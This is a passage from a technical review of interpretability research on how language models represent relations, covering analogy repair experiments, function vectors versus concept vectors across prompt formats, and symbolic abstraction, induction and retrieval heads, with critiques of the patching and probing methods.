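But the second prompt already contains "Persuasion", so a state that encodes only "Jane Austen, English novelist" might be enough for the model to infer "author of". The prompts for the third term also include the answer, as in "x is to George Orwell", so the absolute rates are hard to interpret. The gap between solved and unsolved analogies is more informative because the prompts help both groups equally, though the groups may also contain different relations. A useful control would be to insert a state for "Jane Austen" from a sentence that never mentions *Persuasion*. If the model still continued with "author of", the relation would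 be coming from the second prompt.

### Repairing wrong answers

Lee and colleagues next tried to correct the failures, using three relations: "official language of", "author of" and "composer of". They began by replacing the first pair in each failed analogy with a pair from an analogy the model had solved. For example, if *Persuasion* and Jane Austen had led to the wrong answer for *1984*, another novel and its author might lead to the right one.

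For the remaining failures, they copied the hidden state of the second term into the position of "as", in case the model had extracted the relation but failed to pass it on. They tried every combination of source and destination layers and reported the best one.

| Share of failures fixed | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By patching, out of the rest | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
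| In total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Both experiments provide causal evidence, because changing either the first pair or the state at "as" changed the answer. Lee and colleagues conclude that models often fail to apply a relation even when they have identified it, whereas people mainly struggle to identify it.

A changed answer isn't enough to support that conclusion. Every case in the first experiment started as a failure, so almost any change to the prompt could only help. Some of these answers were probably near misses that a different wording would have corrected. Using first pairs from other failed analogies would show how much of the gain depends on having a good pair. It would also help to know how many correct answers become wrong after a similar swap.

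The patching result is also the best of many attempts. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, which gives 2,304 combinations of source and destination. Suppose 100 failures remain and every combination has a true fix rate of 20%. The measured rates would vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of just 100 independent combinations would be about 30%. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the 2,304 combinations amount to far fewer independent attempts, but the reported maximum is still likely to be too high.

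Choosing the layers on one half of the failures and measuring the gain on the other half would fix this problem. The successful combinations did form a pattern, which is somewhat reassuring because chance alone would not produce one. Patching worked best from the early to middle layers of the second term into the early layers of "as".

Even a gain that survived this test would leave open what the patch transfers. The state at "Jane Austen" contains the relation, perhaps, but also the fact that she is a person and a writer. Three comparisons would narrow this down:

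- Patch in the second term of another analogy with the same relation. If the relation is what helps, this should work about as well.
- Patch in a term of the same kind from a different relation, such as a composer's name in place of an author's. If this works equally well, the model may only need to know that the answer is a person.
- Patch the same state into a different position. If the gain is similar, "as" has no special role in passing the relation on.

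Without these, the experiment shows that extra information from the second term can correct some wrong answers, but not yet that the missing information was the relation.

### Analogies between stories

Four-term analogies don't test whether a model can find correspondences, so Lee and colleagues also used 360 questions about short stories. For each question, the model read a source story and chose between a target, which had a similar structure but shared few words with the source, and a distractor, which shared many of the source's nouns. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the target with the options in both orders, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B answered 197 correctly, or 55%.

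Lee and colleagues then trained linear probes to tell the source paired with its target from the source paired with its distractor. The probes read the output of each attention head at the final token. In layers 20 to 30, they averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the middle layers represent analogical structure separately from shared vocabulary.

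The data also fit a simpler explanation, that the probe detects repeated words rather than structure. Distractors share nouns with the source and targets don't, so a probe could get most cases right this way. The original dataset also includes unrelated stories, which Lee and colleagues left out. These stories share little with the source in wording or structure, so a probe should separate them from the targets only if it responds to structure.

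The last measure, the Mutual Alignment Score, looks for correspondences between individual tokens. Let the source story have $m$ tokens and the candidate story $n$. Two tokens are a mutual best match if each is the other's nearest token by cosine similarity. The score is

$$M = \frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m, n)}.$$

Suppose that the source has three tokens, the candidate has two, and their similarities are as follows:

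| | air | lungs |
|---|---|---|
| water | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| house | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| flows | 0.6 | 0.5 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's closest match, as are "house" and "lungs". "Flows" is closest to "air", but "air" is closer to "water", so that pair does not count. The score is therefore $2/2 = 1$. Lee and colleagues show a real example with the same two matches.

When the model answered correctly, the source had a higher score with the target than with the distractor, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the distractor scored higher in most layers. Shared nouns can't explain the result for correct answers, since they should raise the distractor's score. That result is therefore better evidence of structural alignment than the probe results are.

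The link between alignment and correct answers is still a correlation, because Lee and colleagues did not change the alignment to see whether the answers changed. Some story pairs may have clearer parallels, which would produce both higher alignment scores and more correct answers. In Gentner's theory, water should correspond to air because each plays the same part in a system of relations. But the score measures the alignment of one token at a time, so it can be high even when the relations do not match.

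## Are the parts that represent a relation the parts that drive the answer?

Feucht and colleagues did their vector arithmetic outside the model, but two groups had already tested a different kind of vector inside a model in 2023. They extracted it from prompts with worked examples and inserted it into a prompt without examples. The model then performed the task the examples had shown. The same vector worked for many different words, so it seemed to encode the relation itself.

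Later work found that the heads that produce such vectors are mostly different from the heads that represent a relation most consistently. It is still unclear whether or how the two sets work together.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Both groups studied in-context learning, where a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" shows the model what to do. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, saved an intermediate layer's hidden state at the last arrow of such a prompt. The word before that arrow was a dummy, so the saved state contained nothing about the word they would test. They then gave the model a new word and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the state at the arrow with the saved one.

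With the saved state, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with examples, but without it they reached only 10–20%. The saved state could also override the examples in a prompt. When the prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense but the saved state came from "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the effect to individual attention heads. They ranked the heads by patching, took the average output of each top head over many prompts for one task, and added these averages together. For GPT-J, this function vector used only 10 of the model's 448 heads. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model raised accuracy on six tasks, with no examples in the prompt, from 5.5% to 57.5%. (These figures cover only words that the model got right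 when it had ten examples.)

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

A function vector works differently from a word2vec offset. The antonym vector can make the model produce opposites, which a constant offset cannot do, and it has much less effect when added in the late layers. Todd and colleagues therefore think it triggers nonlinear computation in subsequent layers that finds the answer.

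These results gave some reason to treat the vector as the relation, since averaging over many prompts should remove most information about particular words, and the averaged vector worked in unfamiliar contexts. But a vector can also improve a model's answers without encoding the intended relation. The forum post *The imposters among us* describes vectors for moving forward by a given number of months, extracted from Llama-3.2-3B with prompts that used only a few different months. The worst set of vectors tripled accuracy, from 8% to 26%, but 95% of the outputs were a month next to the one in the question, whatever the intended shift. Such answers are sometimes right for shifts of 1 or 11 months, which was enough to raise the average. The test covered only one small model and one family of tasks, but it shows why researchers should examine the wrong answers as well as the average accuracy.

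### Two scores for the same head

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether function vectors stay the same when the relation stays the same and only the format of the prompt changes. They used seven relations:

- antonym (hot → cold)
- synonym (big → large)
- category (apple → fruit)
- cause and effect (rain → wet)
- translation (house → maison)
- present to past tense (run → ran)
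- singular to plural (cat → cats)

Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

Opiełka and colleagues gave every attention head two scores. The first measures its effect on the answer. Take the antonym prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" and a corrupted version, "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", whose examples no longer show a consistent relation. Run the corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, but replace the output of head $a$ with $\bar a$, its average output on intact antonym prompts. The head's causal indirect effect is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer $y$, here "dirty":

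$$\text{CIE}(a \mid \tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

If the probability of "dirty" rises from 5% to 25%, the effect is 0.20. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean over the corrupted prompts $\tilde P_d$ of each dataset $d$, and then over all the datasets $D$:

$$\text{AIE}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_d|}\sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_d}\text{CIE}(a \mid \tilde p).$$

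The second score uses RSA. For each head, the researchers computed the cosine similarity of its outputs for every pair of prompts. They compared this table, $S_a$, with a table $T$ that has a 1 where two prompts share a relation, whatever their formats, and a 0 elsewhere. The score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two tables:

$$\text{Concept-RSA}(a) = \rho(S_a,\, T).$$

An example with four prompts shows how the scores can disagree. Two prompts ask for antonyms and two ask for categories, and each relation has one open-ended and one multiple-choice prompt. Of the six pairs of prompts, two share a relation and two others share a format. A head whose outputs are similar only for the pairs that share a relation has a concept score of 1, compared with −0.5 for a head whose outputs are similar only for the pairs that share a format.

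The head with the lower concept score may still have a large AIE, because AIE measures how much a head's output raises the probability of "dirty", not how similar that output is across formats. The head with a perfect concept score may have an AIE of zero if no later component uses its output.

### Different heads at the top

Summing the outputs of the heads with the highest AIE gives a function vector, and doing the same for the heads with the highest concept scores gives what Opiełka and colleagues call a concept vector. The table shows how many top heads the two rankings share. The last column gives the overlap expected between two random sets of 100 heads.

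| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the two sets of heads are largely distinct, although they lie in similar layers. This fairly describes the highest-ranked heads, but it is less clear that the two properties are unrelated across the whole model, because the top 100 heads overlap roughly three times as often as they would by chance, or more. The lack of overlap in the top five is weak evidence that the sets are distinct, since two random sets of five from Llama 3.1 70B's 5,120 heads would almost never share one.

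The vectors also differed in Llama 3.1 70B, where concept vectors grouped mainly by relation and function vectors by format. Function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but for a single relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. The multiple-choice vectors still formed their own group when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter. Concept vectors also depended partly on format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a format type.

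### What near-perpendicular vectors can share

The perpendicular function vectors seem to show that the model represents "antonym" one way for open-ended questions and another way for multiple choice. Opiełka and colleagues examined the three heads in Llama 3.1 70B that ranked in the top ten for every format and found that the heads' outputs were also nearly perpendicular across formats. They infer that if these heads contain an abstract version of the relation, it is not available in a common linear form, because cosine similarity should have detected one.

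That inference does not follow, because a large format component can hide a smaller one for the relation. Let every vector be

$$v = 3f + r,$$

where $f$ is a direction of length 1 for the format, $r$ is a direction of length 1 for the relation, and all these directions are perpendicular. Two vectors with the same format but different relations have a cosine similarity of $9/10$. Two vectors with the same relation but different formats have a similarity of $1/10$. These numbers look much like the reported ones, yet $r$ is exactly the same in both formats, and a later layer could read it from either. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would remove $f$ and raise the similarity across formats to 1.

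The patching results suggest that the heads share something useful across formats. Opiełka and colleagues took head outputs from prompts in one format and inserted them into corrupted prompts in another. Inserting the best head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. In all six combinations of formats, the top five heads included some of the usual function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. The separation between the two kinds of head is therefore unlikely to have arisen only because the original patching stayed within one format. However, when the target was a multiple-choice prompt, the largest effect was only 0.01 or 0.02, so the rankings for those two combinations are weak evidence.

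*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives another reason not to judge function by angle. Nadaf extracted vectors with one wording of a task and used them with another, for 4,032 pairs of wordings across 12 tasks and six models. For the tasks that worked best, changing the wording reduced accuracy only slightly. Once Nadaf controlled for the task, the cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most about an additional 1% of the variation in transfer. The result does not carry over directly, because these vectors were differences between average hidden states, not sums of head outputs, and the wordings did not include multiple choice.

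### Steering "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues also tested the effect of adding each kind of vector to the model. They wrote ambiguous prompts with three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, followed by two English-to-French translations and then a new word, such as "salty →". Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to the antonym "sweet".

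They then added an antonym vector, taken from prompts in one of the three formats. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

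The function vector from English prompts worked best. The one from French prompts produced the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector favoured "sweet" every time.

The "salty" example is unusually favourable to concept vectors, whose gains were usually clearly smaller than those of function vectors when the formats matched. But the effect of concept vectors changed less with the source format. Opiełka and colleagues measured this with KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. They compared the model's predictions after adding the English vector with its predictions after adding the French or multiple-choice one, and found a smaller difference for concept vectors. Weak vectors score well on this measure, because two vectors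 that do nothing leave the predictions identical. The "salty" results are more convincing because the concept vectors' effects were large as well as similar across formats.

A test in Spanish shows that these vectors encode more than an instruction to give an English antonym. The researchers mixed Spanish antonyms with translations into English in the prompt, then added a concept vector taken from English antonym prompts. For "vivo" (alive), the vector steered the model towards the Spanish antonym, "muerto", rather than an English word. Apparently, the prompt determined the language while the vector strengthened the antonym relation.

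Concept vectors therefore influence answers, but they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study with the same two Llama models, accuracy in this setting was 14% and 2% with concept vectors, compared with 50% and 58% with function vectors. Concept vectors seem able to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests but not to introduce one.

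The other limit is that the best settings in the 2026 study multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15. Steering at that strength shows that later layers can respond to the direction, but not that they respond to it at its normal size.

### Are there two separate mechanisms?

One explanation is that the model has two parallel mechanisms. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might belong to a backup circuit that contributes little while the main one is working. They point out that the two sets of heads lie in similar layers and that patching never selected the concept heads.

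Models seem to have more than one way of representing a task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples. In each Llama model they describe, the two methods shared only 4 to 7 of their top 20 heads. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, though in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both.

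But a small overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, since two different sets of heads may have the same function. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads by how much their outputs on a task differed from their average behaviour. Only two or three of the ten heads were also selected by patching, yet neither set consistently produced better function vectors.

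The 2025 study offers better evidence that a model can answer correctly without the most abstract representation. It included the relations "previous" and "next", both in familiar lists such as the days of the week and in artificial sequences. No head had a concept score above 0.16 for these relations, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for verbal ones. Llama 3.1 70B still correctly answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists and 62% of those about artificial sequences. The model may represent "next" in a nonlinear form that the score can't detect, as the paper acknowledges. If it has no such representation, format-specific mechanisms are enough to produce many correct answers.

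### Do concept heads act upstream?

Opiełka and colleagues also suggest that concept heads detect the relation and function-vector heads then use it. If so, the two sets would be successive parts of one mechanism.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found heads that seem to work this way. They applied the logit lens to each head's output and looked for words that describe the task instead of answering it. For antonym prompts, some heads produced "opposite" and "reverse". For capitals, one head produced "cities" whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt.

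They then increased the heads' outputs in prompts that the model had answered wrongly. This corrected some answers, and more of the later "retrieval heads", whose outputs represent the answer itself, produced the right word. This is causal evidence that heads representing a task across different prompts can influence the heads that supply the answer. The task-describing heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

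It is not known whether the heads Yang and colleagues found are the same as Opiełka and colleagues' concept heads. Yang and colleagues selected heads separately for each task, based on the words the heads produce, while the concept score measures how well a head distinguishes all seven relations at once. The upstream account also needs an explanation for why patching missed the concept heads. All later layers recompute their outputs after a patch, so patching should detect a head's effect on the answer even if the head acts through other heads.

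### The limits of testing one head at a time

Patching heads one at a time can miss an upstream head if the answer depends on several such heads together. For example, three concept heads might each add 1 unit to an "antonym" direction, and a later head might respond only when the total reaches 2. In the corrupted prompt the total is 0. Patching any one of the three raises it to 1, so the answer does not change and all three have an AIE of zero. Patching two of them together would restore the answer.

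Averaging over tasks can also hide effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that the same head can support the right answer in one task and oppose it in another, and these effects may cancel in the AIE.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested heads in groups. They gave 17 models sequences such as AAABAAA, written with words or symbols, and asked for the next item, in this case B. They then zeroed the outputs of more and more heads, starting with those that had the highest patching scores or the highest concept scores, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of random heads.

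Removing the function-vector heads did the most damage, with an extra loss that peaked at 42.6 percentage points when 12.5% of heads were removed. For concept heads, the extra loss peaked at 20.7 points when 19.5% of heads were removed. Removing concept heads did more harm than removing random heads in all 17 models, so the heads with high concept scores do appear to affect the answer.

These groups are very large, however. In Llama 3.1 70B, 19.5% is about 1,000 heads, and two random sets of that size would share about 195. If the overlap is larger than chance, as it was for the top 100 heads in the verbal tasks, some of the damage may come from function-vector heads that also have high concept scores. Removing only heads with a high concept score and a low patching score would avoid this problem. The task is also quite different from finding an antonym.

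Pinier and colleagues also found that performance can fall while the concept heads still contain the right information. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 130 heads that attend mainly to repeated symbols lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern every time from the outputs of later concept heads.

There is strong evidence that the heads with the largest individual effects are not the ones that represent relations most consistently. The evidence that the two sets of heads belong to separate mechanisms is much weaker, and the group results suggest that concept heads play some role in producing the answer. Patching several concept heads together in a corrupted prompt, while recording the outputs of the function-vector heads, would help show whether concept heads act upstream of the function-vector heads or form a backup circuit. If they act upstream, the function-vector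 outputs should move back towards their normal values, and holding those outputs fixed should remove most of the improvement in the answer. If they form a backup circuit, patching them should improve the answer without going through the function-vector heads, and the effect should grow when those heads are disabled.

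## Do models solve relational tasks with abstract symbols?

A model that continues "hot → cold, big →" can draw on what it has learned about those words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) removed this help by using arbitrary tokens, so an example shows only which tokens repeat. They concluded that Llama-3.1 70B solves such problems by processing symbols, in that it replaces tokens with abstract variables, predicts which variable comes next, and then looks up the token it stands for.

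One of the researchers, Taylor Webb, later helped train small models on a similar task. These models developed the first part of the mechanism but seem to finish the task differently.

### A task without familiar words

Each problem has two complete examples and an unfinished one:

- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, ?

The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under the other rule, ABB, the third item repeats the second, so the answer would be "ixe". Yang and colleagues drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and never reused a token across the examples in a problem. Llama-3.1 70B answered 95% of the problems correctly. Psychologists used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules.

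A network can't solve the task in general from associations between tokens, because "ks" is equally likely to be the A or the B of its example. The answer depends on whether the third item in the earlier examples repeats the first or the second. A network could still do well by learning facts about individual tokens if the same few tokens kept appearing in the same roles.

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied the strictest version of the task, in which the test uses symbols that never appeared in training. Suppose a network learns to label AA and BB "same" and AB and BA "different", and then has to label CC and CD. They proved that a classical MLP, made only of feed-forward layers, fails this test however much training data it has. To such a network, C in first place and C in second place are unrelated inputs. Swapping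 C and D in second place turns CC into CD but doesn't change the training data, so training cannot teach the network to label the two pairs differently.

They also proved that a wide enough one-layer transformer can learn to label new symbols if its training data are plentiful and varied. But transformers with large embeddings fail when the answer is a symbol they have never seen.

### Three kinds of attention head

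Yang and colleagues propose that three sets of heads solve the problem above in turn.

Symbol abstraction heads act in the early layers. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the earlier "iac" in the example and copies its position, "first", instead of the token itself. Yang and colleagues treat this position as the variable A. In an ABB example, the head would copy "second", or B.

Symbolic induction heads act in the middle layers, at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third item of each finished example, where the abstraction heads have left an A, and predict that A comes next. Retrieval heads in later layers use this A as a pointer to the first item of the unfinished example and copy "ks" from there.

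### Separating a role from a token

To test the proposal, Yang and colleagues needed to change a token's role without changing the token, and the reverse. They built two pairs of prompts:

| Pair | Prompt that receives the patch | Prompt that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe → ks | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks → ks |
| Token | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe → ks | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks → ixe |

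In the role pair, both answers are "ks", but "ks" is the A of one prompt and the B of the other. If a head's output carries only the token, patching it should change nothing. If it carries the role, patching it should shift the model's prediction towards "ixe", the B of the original prompt. In the token pair, both prompts follow the same rule, so patching a head should shift the prediction towards "ixe" only if the head carries the answer token.

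Let $c$ be the original prompt, $c^*$ the same prompt with the patch, $y$ the original answer ("ks") and $y^*$ the expected new one ("ixe"). With $f(c)[y]$ for the logit of $y$, the patching score is

$$s = \big(f(c^*)[y^*] - f(c^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c)[y^*] - f(c)[y]\big).$$

If the logits for "ks" and "ixe" are 10 and 6 before the patch and 9 and 8 after it, the score is $-1 - (-4) = 3$. The model still answers "ks", so a positive score shows that the patch shifted the logits in the predicted direction, but not necessarily that it changed the answer.

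In the role pair, patches had an effect in the early layers at the third item of each example, and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. In the token pair, they had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. The proposal predicts these positions and this order. The strongest symbol abstraction heads scored roughly 0.5, and the strongest heads of the other two kinds scored about 1. A score of 0.5 multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by only about 1.6, so no single head determines the answer.

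The attention patterns also fit this account. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. Symbolic induction heads attended from the end of the prompt to the third items, and retrieval heads attended to the token that would be the answer.

RSA then tested what the heads' outputs represent. The table gives the correlations for two hypotheses.

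| Heads | Grouping by role | Grouping by token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The abstraction heads' outputs therefore keep some information about the token. But a linear probe trained on problems with one set of tokens could decode the role from the heads' outputs on problems with entirely different tokens, with 98.6% accuracy for abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads. So at least part of each output represents the role in the same way regardless of the token.

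Finally, Yang and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of heads of each kind, starting with the highest-scoring, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads for the same effect. They conclude that all three sets of heads are necessary and sufficient, where "sufficient" means only that patching the heads changes the output as predicted.

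Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, reports larger effects on the answers themselves. Patching in states from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. Patches from the induction stage worked even when the two prompts had no tokens in common, which is good evidence that the information they carry is not tied to particular tokens.

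### How general is the mechanism?

Yang and colleagues found all three kinds of head in each Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 model they tested. The four GPT-2 models, which did poorly on the task, had few or no symbol abstraction heads.

They also repeated the patching with letter strings, where "i j k" becomes "i j l", and with synonyms and antonyms. The three stages appeared in the same order, but not always in the same heads. In the verbal task, the symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other. If a single set of heads manipulated variables for every relation, the scores would not be negatively correlated.

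Retrieval can only return a token already in the prompt, so these tasks also need a further step. For letter strings, the feed-forward layers had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model first retrieves the letter and then moves it one place along the alphabet. Merullo and colleagues found a similar process for capital cities, in which the model's state supplies the entity and a feed-forward block turns it into the answer.

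The scores of symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.86 with the scores that identify function-vector heads, but only 0.11 with those for ordinary induction heads, which copy literal sequences. Opiełka and colleagues found that the outputs of function-vector heads varied with the prompt's format much more than those of concept-vector heads did. Even if the outputs of symbolic induction heads don't depend on the particular tokens, they may also vary with the prompt's format, although no one has shown this for the ABA task.

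### A rotation in place of a lookup

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on only the ABA and ABB rules. Each prompt had one example followed by two more tokens, such as "iac ilege iac ks ixe", and the model had to supply the next token.

Three heads in the first layer passed the patching, attention and RSA tests for symbol abstraction heads. The models did not develop symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Li and Webb propose that the state at the final position instead holds both query tokens, each in a subspace for its role. The model then rotates these subspaces if the rule requires it, which brings the right token to the part of the state that determines the output.

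For example, suppose the state is a pair of numbers $(a, b)$, where $a$ is the token in role A and $b$ is the token in role B. Token X is $+1$ and token Y is $-1$. The output layer uses only $b$. For the query "X Y", the state is $(1, -1)$.

- Under ABB, the model leaves the state alone. The output layer reads $-1$, which is Y.
- Under ABA, the model makes a quarter turn, which takes $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. The state becomes $(1, 1)$, and the output layer reads $1$, which is X.

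The evidence for rotation comes from plots and probes. In principal component plots, the states follow an arc from layer to layer. Li and Webb also trained probes on ABA problems to predict which of two query tokens was the answer, tested them on ABB problems, and then did the reverse. They used the same two tokens throughout. In ABA problems, the answer is always the token in role A, so a probe could learn to track either the role or the answer. In ABB problems, the answer is the token in role B, so the test shows which one the probe learned. Probes for layers 0 to 4 always tracked the role, and probes from layer 7 onwards always tracked the answer, with the change happening in layers 5 and 6.

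This shows that the state changes from representing roles to representing the answer, but not that a rotation causes the change. The probes could give the same result if attention heads copied the chosen token into a separate part of the state, as retrieval heads do in Llama. Li and Webb intervened on the role in the example, but not on the proposed rotation. One could test the rotation by estimating it from some query tokens, applying it to the states for others, and checking whether the answers change as predicted.

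If Li and Webb are right, models can solve similar problems with different geometry. Llama uses the role to find a token at another position, while the small transformer rotates the contents of a single vector. Adding a functor vector, as Minegishi and colleagues proposed, would be a third method. A geometry found in a small model is therefore only a hypothesis about larger models, even when the tasks are nearly the same.

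### Swapping the role

Li and Webb's main measure is a causal one. Let $z_{t^*,\ell}$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at the third token of the example, $t^*$. They averaged this state over 1,000 prompts for each rule:

$$\hat e_{A,\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ABA}}[z_{t^*,\ell}], \qquad \hat e_{B,\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ABB}}[z_{t^*,\ell}].$$

To swap the role in a new ABA prompt, they subtracted one average and added the other, at every layer at once:

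$$z_{t^*,\ell} \leftarrow z_{t^*,\ell} - \hat e_{A,\ell} + \hat e_{B,\ell}.$$

For an ABB prompt, they exchanged the two averages. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires. It is high only if the model represents the role in much the same way for different tokens and uses that representation. The flip rate rose with the diversity of the training data:

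| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Role-token bias | near 0% at full bias | 98% at no bias |

The result for 200 examples is unsurprising, because those models memorised their training data and failed on new problems. Role-token bias is the share of the vocabulary that appears in only one role during training. At full bias, half the tokens are always A and the other half always B, so a model can tell the rule from the third token alone, without checking which earlier token it repeats. As the bias increased, the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero, but accuracy on ordinary test problems stayed near its ceiling.

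Models with equal accuracy can therefore have learned different mechanisms. A behavioural test can also reveal this if the shortcut fails on it. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the tokens, the fully biased model with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but models with larger vocabularies still succeeded.

One complication is that Li and Webb measured the flip rate in the bias experiment on the reversed prompts, where the biased models were already failing, rather than on the ordinary prompts, where accuracy was equal. The vocabulary experiment avoids this problem by comparing models when they first reached 95% accuracy. At that point, models with 100 tokens had a flip rate of 5%, and those with 500 or more had a rate close to 100%.

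With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate also rose sharply if training continued long after the models had mastered the task. The flip rate also depended on model size. When accuracy converged with 50 tokens, it was 0% for the 12-layer model and 96% for a two-layer model, which took longer to learn the task. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

### The same result without attention

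Li and Webb then tested which parts of the transformer are necessary for the mechanism, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The flip rate stayed at 100% when each position had its own feed-forward weights, and also when queries, keys and values shared the same matrix. Replacing the usual comparison of queries and keys with a small learned network lowered it only to about 90%. An MLP with no attention also had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

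This does not contradict the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, because the conditions differ. The proof concerns tokens that never appear in training, while Li and Webb's test prompts are new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary. With five million training prompts and four different tokens in each, an average token appears in about 2,000 prompts. Li and Webb's MLP also uses one embedding table for all positions, so "ks" has the same embedding in first and third place. A classical MLP has to learn that connection separately for every token.

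The experiment shows that a network doesn't need attention to form a role representation that works across thousands of familiar tokens. It doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant, or that the MLP could apply the rule to a token it had never seen. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how the MLP implements the mechanism.

### Binding an entity to its attribute

To use A as a pointer, a model has to record that "ks" is the A of its example. Yang and colleagues assume that it does this by adding a tag to the token's vector. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) had found this mechanism in a different task in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* Their prompts said that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in.

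Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each person and the matching country a shared binding identifier, $k$, which is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. If $e$ is the entity and $a$ its attribute, their states are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms represent the content and the $b$ terms the identifier. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

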